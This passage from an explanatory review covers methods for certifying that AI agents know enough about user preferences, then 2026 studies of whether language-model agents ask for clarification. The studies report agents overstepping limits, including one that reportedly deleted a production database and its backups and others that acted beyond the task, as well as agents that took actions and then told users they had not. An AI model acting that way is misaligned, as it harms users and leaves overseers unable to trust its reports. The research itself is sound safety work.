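Each of the *h* clients revealed at least one new difference that matters, so *h* can't exceed $d^*$. The company only has to count these clients. If five clients out of 1,000 made the company add questions, and δ is 5%, the failure rate is at most 13.6%. With five out of 10,000, it is at most 1.4%, and guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% takes about 13,600 clients.

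The failure rate can't fall much faster than in proportion to $d^*/n$. In some tasks, this procedure has at least an even chance of exceeding a failure rate of $\varepsilon$ when $n$ is at most $(d^* - 1)/(8\varepsilon)$. For five differences and a rate of 1%, that is 50 clients. In these tasks, each of several rare kinds of client has a concern that nobody else has, and the company can't learn of the concern until it meets a client of that kind.

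The bound applies only if the new client comes from the same population as the sample. A company that developed its questions with business travellers can't rely on the bound for families with small children. But the agent can still run the single-person check on a new client's answers and ask more questions if the check fails.

### Confidence from demonstrations

People often show a machine what to do instead of answering questions about it. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) gives the example of a hospital robot that learns from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Before using it, the hospital would want a limit on how much worse the robot's policy could be than the best one. The robot can't calculate this directly because it doesn't know the demonstrator's reward function.

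Brown and Niekum's robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function *R* and updates it after each demonstration. It assumes that in state *s* the demonstrator takes action *a* with probability

$$P(a\mid s,R)=\frac{e^{\,c\,Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\,c\,Q^*_R(s,b)}},$$

where $Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the most reward anyone could expect after taking that action. The number *c* describes how reliable the demonstrator is. At zero they act at random, and at high values they almost never make a mistake. The robot then draws many reward functions from its updated probabilities, calculates how much its policy would lose under each and sorts the losses. The 95% *value-at-risk* is the loss that only 5% of these reward functions exceed. With 1,000 draws this is about the 950th smallest loss, but the robot uses the 961st to allow for luck in the draws.

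In 200 random navigation tasks with unknown terrain costs, the upper bound on a policy's loss averaged 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine. The bound was at least as high as the true loss 98% of the time. An older method's bound averaged 142.59 after one demonstration and 47.53 after nine, although no policy in these tasks could lose more than 10. The older method would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

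A driving experiment showed that a certificate can rank policies wrongly when it has to cover every conceivable reward function. The demonstrator avoided collisions and changed lanes at random. One policy drove safely but preferred the right-hand lane, another ignored other cars, and a third tried to hit them. Brown and Niekum's bound ranked the three correctly. A worst-case bound ranked the safe policy last, behind the one that tried to hit cars, because it ignores likelihood and so had to allow for a demonstrator who cared only about lanes, even though the demonstration made such a person very unlikely.

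### Has the robot seen enough?

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same kind of bound to decide when a robot can stop watching. Since a reward function has no natural unit, they measure regret on a scale from the best policy, at 0, to a policy that acts at random, at 1:

$$r(\pi,R)=\frac{V^*_R-V^{\pi}_R}{V^*_R-V^{\text{random}}_R}.$$

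Here $V^{\pi}_R$ is the value of policy π under *R*, and $V^*_R$ is the highest value any policy can reach. The robot declares the demonstrations sufficient when the value-at-risk of *r* is at most ε, a threshold the person has chosen.

They compared the regret test with two simpler ones in four simulated settings, including a driving task and a lunar lander. One stops when several demonstrations in a row leave the policy unchanged. It was often wrong, because a policy can also stop changing when the latest demonstrations repeat earlier ones. The other sets some demonstrations aside and stops when the policy reproduces them. It was about as accurate as the regret test but needed more demonstrations. On the grid and driving tasks, the regret test hardly ever stopped too early or too late.

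In a study with 11 people, the robot needed demonstrations in 22% of the states in a grid task and 25% in a driving task, compared with between 45% and 69% when it used the simpler tests. Participants rated the resulting policies slightly higher than those from the simpler tests, but the differences were not statistically significant. The robot needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than in the simulations, perhaps because people chose more informative ones than a computer picking at random.

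The scale makes thresholds easy to state, but a small value can mean a large loss. If driving at random would do $100,000 more damage than driving well, a regret of 0.1 is a loss of $10,000. For tasks like this, Trinh and colleagues' alternative test may be more useful. It certifies that the robot's policy improves by a chosen percentage on a policy people already know to be safe.

### Giving the agent a driving test

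The person, or someone who knows their preferences well, can also test the agent. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for the shortest test that shows whether a robot's reward function would lead it to act as the person wants. The robot's reward function can differ from the person's, as long as every policy that is best under it is also best for the person.

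Suppose a tester knows that a traveller values an hour at $75, so that B is the right fare. The tester asks the agent whether it would pay $60 to save three hours, then whether it would pay $140 to save one. An agent that answers yes and then no must value an hour at between $20 and $140, and it will book B at any value in that range.

The general test works in the same way. Let *w′* be the robot's weights on the features of the world, and let $\Phi_{s,a}$ list how much of each feature the person can expect if the robot takes action *a* in state *s* and then does what is best for the person. The robot passes if

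$$w'^\top(\Phi_{s,a}-\Phi_{s,b})>0$$

for every state *s*, every best action *a* and every worse action *b*. The inequality is strict so that a robot with no preferences at all will fail. Many of these conditions are redundant. For a robot that had to cross an island to a goal without entering the water, two questions covered them all.

The proof assumes that the robot acts on the preferences it reports. If the tester can only watch what the robot does, exact verification is impossible, because a robot that takes the right action 99% of the time will probably pass. The tester also may not know the person's reward function. When Brown and colleagues built driving tests from a simulated person's choices, the best tests, one with only six questions, classified every robot correctly. A pilot test built from real people's choices was right 72% of the time.

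### A guarantee over many requests

Suppose a person tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for handling such ambiguous requests. A language model lists up to four possible actions, adds "an option not listed here" and gives each option a confidence score. The robot keeps the options that score above a cutoff. It acts if one option remains, and asks a person to choose if there are more.

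The designers set the cutoff by *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that works even if the model's scores are badly calibrated. Suppose they want the remaining options to include the right action 85% of the time. They collect 400 requests for which they know the right action, and for each request they record one minus the score the model gave that action. They sort these numbers from smallest to largest and take the 341st. If it is 0.8, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.2. For a new request of the same kind, the robot keeps the right action if that action's number is no higher than the 341st. The new number is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order among the other 400, so the chance of this is at least 341/401, or just over 85%.

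The robot asks for help if the plastic bowl scores 0.6 and the metal one 0.3, but it uses the plastic bowl if the scores are 0.9 and 0.05. The guarantee holds even when the scores are poor, but more options then stay above the cutoff, so the robot asks more often. In the experiments, it needed 10–24% less help than with earlier methods.

If each step of a ten-step task had an independent 85% chance of success, the whole task would succeed only about 20% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on complete tasks, using the lowest score the model gave to a correct step. The 85% then applies to the whole task, provided the person chooses correctly whenever the robot asks.

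The 95% in Trinh and colleagues' test is a degree of belief about one person's reward function, whereas Ren and colleagues' 85% is a success rate over many requests. Such a rate can hide poor performance on some of the requests. If 80% of requests are easy and the robot succeeds on 95% of them, it can succeed on only 45% of the others and still reach 85% overall. A fire in the microwave and a cold dinner also each count as one failure, so someone who minds fires much more needs a separate limit on them.

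### What the certificates take for granted

A certificate learned from a person's behaviour depends on how often the agent thinks that person makes mistakes. Suppose an agent is choosing between two fares for a traveller. Fare A is better by $15 if the traveller's time is worth $15 an hour, and fare B is better by $30 if it is worth $30 an hour. The agent considers the two values equally likely, but knows that the traveller booked A when given the same choice on an earlier trip. Brown and Niekum's formula correctly gives a 99.7% probability that A is better if the agent thinks the traveller notices a $15 difference 95% of the time, and 56% if it thinks the traveller notices such a difference only 54% of the time.

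Brown and Niekum saw this problem in a test where the demonstrator often acted at random. Their bound was reliable when the robot expected a fair number of mistakes (*c* between 1 and 10). When the robot assumed a nearly perfect demonstrator (*c* = 50), it treated the mistakes as deliberate, and the bound was often lower than the true loss. Trinh and colleagues found that their robot wrongly declared the demonstrations sufficient less than 5% of the time, as long as fewer than about a fifth of them were flawed. In their user study, 14% of the demonstrations in the grid task were flawed.

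A traveller who always books the cheapest fare may care only about money, or may use a website that hides the travel time. Both explanations predict the same bookings, so the agent can't learn which is true by watching more of them.

Even accurate feedback can leave an agent very uncertain about a person's preferences. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives an example in which an agent must estimate how much Alice prefers one way of driving to another. The true figure is 0.39, but six pieces of accurate feedback are consistent with anything from −0.62 to 1.02, so the agent can't even tell which way she prefers. Its safest estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which could be off by up to 0.82. An agent that picked an arbitrary reward function that fits the feedback could be off by up to twice as much.

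Lazzati and Metelli propose reporting this largest possible error, which shows when feedback isn't enough for the purpose. An agent that uses probabilities can fail to detect this. If the data can't distinguish between two reward functions, their relative probability doesn't change, so the agent may report 95% confidence that comes entirely from its initial assumptions.

A low average error doesn't guarantee a good choice either. In the hidden-city ticket example, the overlooked harm averaged only $2 per booking when human agents made the bookings, but a maximizer caused $2,000 of harm every time. A test of what an agent has learned therefore has to cover the choices the agent would make, and the designers have to repeat it when the agent gains new options.

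### A correct proof with something missing

For the traveller whose hour is worth between $50 and $80, the agent has proved that B is the best fare, with zero regret, using a model that contains only price and hours. But B has a stop in a country where the traveller's prescription medicine is illegal. If the traveller values an hour at $65 and would pay $5,000 to avoid having the medicine confiscated, B's true cost is $5,650 and C's is $725, so booking B has a regret of $4,925.

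The arithmetic is correct, and asking the traveller more about the value of an hour would only make the agent surer of B. The agent would also pass the two-question driving test. A success rate like Ren and colleagues' has one advantage, because the people who label the right answers may know about the medicine even if it is missing from the model. But if one traveller in 500 has this problem, the agent can fail every such traveller and still meet its target.

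Trinh and colleagues assume that the robot and the person share the same features, and Brown and colleagues call this their biggest assumption. They point to methods that let a robot notice when its features can't explain what a person does and ask what is missing. If the traveller turns down a fare that is both cheaper and faster, something else must matter to them. The agent gets this evidence only if it shows the traveller a fare before booking it.

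The agent can also state how large an omission would have to be to invalidate the certificate. When an hour is worth between $50 and $80, B is always at least $60 better than the other two fares. The agent can tell the traveller that B is the best fare unless something other than price and time makes a difference of more than $60. This gives the traveller a reason to look at the route, though it doesn't reveal the problem with the medicine.

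### Certifying how the agent works

Another approach is to let the agent start without knowing enough, and to prove that it will ask for help when it needs to. Most learning theory can't support such a proof because, according to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), nearly all of it assumes that no single mistake is too serious, so an agent can try everything and see what works. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the difficulty with two doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing shows which is which, so an agent can be sure of choosing well only if it can ask a knowledgeable mentor.

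Their agent works out what it would do in each new situation, then looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor took that same action. If that situation is too different from the new one, the agent asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do. Otherwise it acts alone. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions.

The proof relies on an assumption called *local generalization*, which is that advice from one situation remains nearly as good in a similar one. Let μ(*s*, *a*) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and let $\pi^m(s)$ be the mentor's choice there. Then for any two situations *s* and *s′*,

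$$\bigl|\mu(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\bigr|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert.$$

If *L* is 0.5 and the situations are 0.02 apart, using the old advice changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most one percentage point. The agent doesn't have to know *L* or ever observe a reward.

For a task of *T* steps, Plaut and colleagues prove that both the number of questions and the total reward the agent loses compared with the mentor grow no faster than about

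$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The share of steps on which the agent asks therefore shrinks towards zero as tasks get longer, and so does its average loss per step. To get this result, they had to make the *total* added risk of catastrophe shrink to zero, because one early disaster can ruin all the remaining steps. If the added risk over a whole task of 10,000 steps is 0.1%, and each step is worth at most 1, the expected loss from such disasters is at most about 10.

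The decline can be very slow. Ignoring constant factors, an agent that needs only one dimension asks on about 3% of a million steps, but one that needs ten asks on more than half. In a 20-step task with ten dimensions, the formula gives about 17 questions. The guarantee is so more useful for an agent that makes thousands of similar bookings than for one that plans a single trip. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that giving the agent examples at the start could greatly reduce the number of questions.

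The agent is also only as safe as its mentor. The mentor can be imperfect, but the proof compares the agent with what the mentor would have done, so an agent whose mentor never checks the rules on medicines may not check them either. The mentor also has to answer before the agent acts.

Finally, the agent has to measure exactly how similar two situations are. This amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. The agent doesn't need a list of everything the traveller cares about, but its measure of similarity has to reflect any difference that makes the mentor's earlier advice unsafe. If its description of a trip leaves out the traveller's medicine, the agent will treat a stop in a country that bans the medicine like the last fifty stops and book the flight without asking.

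## How well do language-model agents judge whether they know enough?

There is no proof that today's language-model agents will ask for help when they need it. When an instruction leaves something out, the agent has to notice the gap, judge whether it matters, and then ask or act. In 2026, several groups tested this by removing details from complete instructions and recording what the agents did.

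### "The old one"

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents tasks in DevOps (the work of keeping live software running), such as deleting old files, rolling back releases and silencing alerts. Mistakes in this work can be very expensive. The paper describes an agent that was assigned a task on a company's test system and reportedly deleted the production database and its backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

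The researchers built 69 tasks from documented incidents, security flaws and tool behaviour. They wrote a complete instruction for each task and then varied three things:

- how clearly the instruction stated the action, in four levels
- how precisely it identified the object, in four levels, from a unique name down to phrases like "the old one" that fitted several candidates
- whether the action would affect a contained system or a shared one, where a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it

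This gave 32 versions of each task and 2,208 in all. The agent's surroundings and the right action stayed the same across all 32 versions of a task, so any change in behaviour came from the wording. The agents ran commands without anyone approving them first.

A program compared the system before and after each run. An agent crossed a boundary if it changed the wrong object or did more than the task required, for example by using too broad a command. The table shows the results for three models. Each model ran inside a *harness*, the software that gives it tools and carries out its commands.

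| Harness and model | Right action, nothing more | Crossed a boundary | Asked | Refused or put off acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% | 28.2% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 18.8% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% | 12.6% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% | 7.0% |

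Some runs fit none of these categories. When the agents acted, they crossed a boundary 56–68% of the time. DeepSeek-v4 took the right action most often and also crossed boundaries most often, because it acted in 83% of its runs. A test that counted only completed tasks would have ranked it first.

The harness strongly affected how often a model asked the user questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's own Codex harness as in OpenCode. In OpenCode, it more often described a plan and stopped. Ji and colleagues suspect that this is because Codex gives the model a ready-made way to ask questions, but they didn't test this.

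Agents did worst when the instruction described the object vaguely. When they acted on an instruction that named the object exactly, they did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time. With the vaguest descriptions, this fell to 8.6%. Vague descriptions of the action lowered the figure from 50.9% to 29.4%. Agents also asked more often as the object became vaguer, probably because they could see the candidates and ask which one the user meant. A vague action gives an agent less to ask about, and agents asked less often at the vaguest level than at the second vaguest.

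Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). By the regret standard, an agent needs to know more before acting on a shared system, because a wrong guess there does more harm. The agents also did more than the task required in 60% of runs on deployment and traffic tasks and 77% on infrastructure and monitoring tasks, compared with between 14% and 38% in the other seven areas. Ji and colleagues recommend keeping a person in the loop for shared systems, whatever the instruction says.

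Missing information doesn't explain all of these violations. Even when the instruction named the object exactly, agents went further than necessary in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted. Some of those instructions were vague in other ways, but an agent that knows exactly what the user wants can still run a clumsy command that does too much. The test also counts only one action as correct for each task, and a few of the actions it counts as wrong may have been defensible.

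### One detail apart

An agent could avoid every violation by never acting, so *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives no credit for that. The test contains 263 pairs of tasks, set in simulated services for things like travel, files and payments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail of the instruction, the surroundings or the tools. The agent should carry out one task and either refuse the other or ask about it. A pair counts only if the agent gets both right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that chooses at random scores at most 25% on average.

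Of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 59.5% and 59.4%, and GPT-4o scored lowest, at 33.0%. On average, the models succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out, but held back on only 59.1% of those they should not have.

Only two of the test's eight categories are about gaps in the instruction; the others include contradictory evidence, broken tools and risks that emerge partway through. The models averaged 51% when the instruction lacked a necessary detail and 39% when it was ambiguous about what to do. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ranked first overall, scored 69% in the first case and 33% in the second.

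Being better at the tasks didn't make models better at judging when to hold back. A model that completed one task in a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on the other. Newer Claude and Gemini models held back more reliably than older ones, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families became better at acting but worse at holding back. As in the DevOps tests, the consequences of a task had little effect on the models' behavior. They refused 63.0% of the time when the task would change something and 62.0% when it only called for information.

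The order of an agent's actions can matter as much as whether it notices the problem. In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. An agent that read the whole request first could have asked about it before cancelling. In 2.6% of the runs where agents should have held back, they took the action and then told the user that they hadn't. Liu and colleagues caught most of these cases because they checked the record of each agent's actions as well as its final message.

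However, the test gives an agent the same credit for refusing as for asking a question, even though a traveller who forgot to give the date of a flight could answer the question and get the booking. A high score therefore shows that an agent is good at holding back, but not necessarily that it is good at finding out what it needs.

### Reports that answer a different question

The next test involves less dangerous work. A *deep research agent* searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, began by finding out what people leave out of their requests. Three junior researchers used such an agent for two weeks and reworded their questions when the answers disappointed them. Of the 176 first attempts that lacked something, 45% lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or place, 37% lacked a technical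 term and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as the criteria for a comparison. (Some lacked more than one.)

The researchers then removed the same kinds of detail from the questions in three existing tests and gave both versions to three agents. They sorted the responses by whether the agent asked the user, stated an assumption and went ahead, or went ahead with no sign of noticing that details were missing. The results below are for the largest test, with every kind of detail removed.

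| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Didn't notice | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% | 65% |
| DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% | 63% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% | 60% |

The score measures how well a report answers the *original* question. For the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the citations stayed about as accurate as before, so a reader could easily trust an accurately cited report on the wrong subject. One question asked about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after a tonsillectomy. When the researchers removed the mention of the tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mostly about people coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

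But in some cases, failing to notice a gap did no harm. Another question asked how methotrexate works in moderate-to-severe eczema. When the severity was left out of the question, DR Tulu's report still got full marks. Asking the user about it would have wasted time, yet the study counts a run like this as unaware if the agent doesn't mention the gap. The percentages in the table therefore include both gaps that could change the answer and gaps that couldn't.

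Removing preferences alone usually hurt performance less than removing scope or technical terms, and the difference often wasn't statistically significant. This fits the idea that many preferences don't affect the best choice, but it may also reflect how the tests award points.

Stating an assumption didn't prevent the reports from losing quality either. In three of four comparisons, reports with stated assumptions lost more quality than those from agents that hadn't noticed anything missing. Wen and colleagues suggest this may be because agents notice a gap mainly when it is large. A stated assumption at least lets the reader see what went wrong and ask again.

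### What the companies ask of their models

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's guidance for its models, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). To avoid mistakes like this, the assistant should work out which actions depend on its assumptions about the user's goals, and ask when appropriate. This is close to the test for sufficient knowledge, since an assumption matters only if a different one would change the action.

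OpenAI published an updated and reorganized Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection describes how earlier conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what someone wants. Under the Spec, models should also consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions.

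Context can fill many gaps in what an agent knows about a person's preferences, but it can also mislead, as when a traveller flies economy only because their employer insists. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice. Its main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in a difficult case.

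Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, in the version published in January 2026, says that stopping to wait for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task. It suggests finding a way to ask someone while continuing to work, or making choices that are clear and easy to reverse. It advises special caution before destructive actions, because that is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

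The models that Ji and Liu tested, including models from both companies, fell well short of this. Higher stakes hardly changed how often the agents held back.

### Rewarding a useful question

Models rarely ask questions, partly because developers mostly train them to answer. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes CIGAsk, a training method that rewards a model for asking at the right time and for asking something useful. In one test example, a user requests a company's operating loss carryforward, a tax figure, but the table lists one for 2018 and another for 2019. The model should ask which year the user means.

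To measure how useful a question was, the method looks at what the user's reply did for the answer. Let *y*\* be the correct answer, *h* the conversation including the user's reply *u*, and $h\setminus u$ the same conversation with the reply deleted. The reward is in proportion to

$$\mathrm{IG}=\ln P_{\text{ref}}(y^*\mid h)-\ln P_{\text{ref}}(y^*\mid h\setminus u).$$

If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 80%, the gain is ln 4, or about 1.4. If the reply makes no difference, the gain is zero. The probabilities come from a frozen copy of the model, so the measure doesn't drift as the model learns. (Value of information, by contrast, measures how much an answer improves the choice.)

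A second reward trains the model when to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one. It gets nothing for not asking about a clear request, so it can't earn reward by never asking.

On questions about financial tables, a model with seven billion parameters scored 0.795 out of 1 for its answers. After ordinary training on examples, the same model scored 0.581 and never asked a clarifying question. The higher-scoring version asked one for about 87% of the ambiguous requests, but also for about 26% of the clear ones. Only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so out of 1,000 requests, the model would seek clarification on roughly 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones. Roughly three in five of the users it interrupted would have had nothing to clear up.

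*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a similar reward for agents that handle customer service in simulated shops and airlines. A small separate model monitors the agent's actions and decides whether to ask the customer a question. This raised the success rate from 16.5% to 18.3% on shop tasks and from 14.3% to 17.3% on airline tasks, and added about one step to each conversation. The airline gain amounts to only one or two tasks, because there were 50 in total. When the researchers instead rewarded questions that another model judged to be well written, success on the airline tasks fell to 8.0%.

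The researchers also found that the simulated customer had to be fairly unhelpful during training. If the customer reveals everything in reply to "Can you tell me more?", the model earns a high reward for a question that requires no thought. They therefore used a customer that gives details only in reply to specific, relevant questions.

### Unsure of the action or unsure of the request?

An agent looking for a shirt should keep looking if it is unsure because the shop has dozens of similar ones, but it should probably ask if it is unsure because the user didn't mention a colour. A single confidence score doesn't distinguish these two kinds of uncertainty. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tried a simple method that needs no training. Before each action, the agent rates its confidence in the action and, separately, how incomplete the request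 is on a scale from 0 to 1. It asks the user for clarification when the incompleteness rating is at least 0.5.

Matsnev tested this with five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, removing details from half of the requests. The test used the F1 score, which combines how often the agent's questions were justified with how often it asked when it should have. F1 averaged 0.68 on the household tasks, 73% higher than with a single confidence score, and 0.46 on the shopping tasks.

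These scores look less impressive beside that of an agent that asks about every request. Half its questions would be justified and it would never miss a gap, so its F1 would be 0.67. The new method barely beat that on the household tasks and did much worse on the shopping tasks. Nobody would want an agent that always asks, but F1 doesn't penalize it much when half the requests are incomplete. The paired test that Liu and colleagues use would give the same agent zero.

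The extra ratings also seem to have distracted the models. Across five sets of tasks, the average success rate was 27.0% with the separate ratings, compared with 28.6% with a single confidence score that the agent didn't keep in memory. Matsnev found that the agents sometimes spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the task.

### Which missing details matter?

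Both training and prompting work better if the agent knows what is worth asking about. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this in software repair, where an agent tries to fix a fault described in a report. They used a language model to remove information from real reports and measured the effect on 700 cases. The agent fixed 43.8% of the faults when given complete reports and 23.7% when given incomplete ones.

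They measured how much each kind of detail mattered using *Shapley values*, which divide the credit for a result among the things that contributed to it. Error messages and similar evidence of the failure received the most credit (0.183), followed by guidance on how to make the repair (0.098) and a description of what the software should do instead (0.057). The margins of error overlap, so this order is rough, but it suggests that for this kind of task an agent may do better to ask what went wrong than to ask what the user wants in general.

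They also compared questions that a user could answer with questions that a user couldn't. When asked to "share the stack trace", the list of steps a program was carrying out when it failed, the user can copy it from the screen. But the user would have to do the agent's work to explain the order in which the program runs its internal components.

The researchers then trained a small model called CLARITI to ask questions before a separate agent began the repair. They rewarded questions that were specific to the fault, that the user could answer, and that sought information not already in the report about the details that mattered most. They tested it on 250 incomplete reports.

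| Before the repair | Faults fixed | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 asks | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI asks | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| The agent gets the complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI made up three quarters of the difference in faults fixed between incomplete and complete reports. It fixed only three more of the 250 faults than GPT-5, so its main improvement was asking 41% fewer questions. Without the reward for answerable questions, the agent fixed only 24.4% of the faults, hardly more than with no questions. Even with all the rewards, only about 37% of CLARITI's questions had an answer in the complete report, about the same share as GPT-5's.

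### Tracing an action back to the request

Another approach is to check each action an agent proposes before the agent carries it out. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes a system that looks for the origin of each part of an action in the user's request, the descriptions of the agent's tools or the results of earlier steps. The system checks only actions that change something, such as sending money, so it doesn't check searches.

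Suppose a user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel. The system makes three checks:

1. **The tool.** If the agent is about to use the tool that *sends* money, the system blocks it, because that tool doesn't serve the request.
2. **The details.** If the agent requests $300, the system finds no source for that amount and blocks the action. The amount doesn't have to appear word for word. An agent can work out $1,700 from two months' rent at $850.
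3. **The interpretation.** If the user had only forwarded a demand for payment and written "handle it", the agent could pay, decline or ask. The system looks for other actions that would fit the request equally well, and blocks the proposed one if it finds any.

For the third check, the system doesn't show its language model the agent's proposed action, because the model might otherwise just find reasons to approve it.

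The researchers compared this system with asking a language model directly whether an action matched the user's intent. On 148 faulty runs, mostly from incomplete requests, the direct method missed 44.3% of the problems and the new system missed 2.1%, averaged over 11 models. On 62 faulty runs from another test, the direct method missed 32.4% and the new system missed 18.7%. The new system also interrupted fewer successful runs, 13.0% compared with 31.2%. On 34 runs that two of the researchers had judged fully in line with the request, it didn't raise significantly more false alarms, but a moderate increase could easily go unnoticed in so few runs.

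The third check requires more knowledge than the agent needs to act safely. If a traveller asks for "a flight", fares A, B and C all fit the request, so the check, taken literally, would stop the agent from booking B even if B were the best fare at every plausible value of the traveller's time. The system can also approve a harmful action when the user leaves out a constraint. If a traveller asks for fare B by name, every part of the booking has a source in the request, but the request doesn't mention that the traveller's medicine is illegal where the plane stops.

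### Real users

In most of these experiments, the researchers removed a detail, so they knew what a good question would be about. A real request has gaps that nobody has listed, including some that the user doesn't know about. A simulated user also has the right answer ready. In the software tests, it could look up the complete report, while a real person who noticed the fault might know more or less than the report contains. The two-week study of junior researchers is closer to real use, but it only supplied examples of what people leave out.

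The tests also measure the burden on users poorly. Ji and colleagues measure violated boundaries, and Deng and colleagues measure task success and count the extra steps. None of the experiments measures how long a person takes to answer or how annoying they find it. Counting questions helps, but one question can ask for several things. In an example from Vijayvargiya and colleagues, a smaller version of GPT-5 asked in one question for the user's build process, commands, configuration and any custom scripts.

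People can also stop paying attention when an agent asks too often. Anthropic has reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those approvals may well be right, but someone who has just approved fifty harmless commands may not read the next one carefully, even if it would delete the production database.
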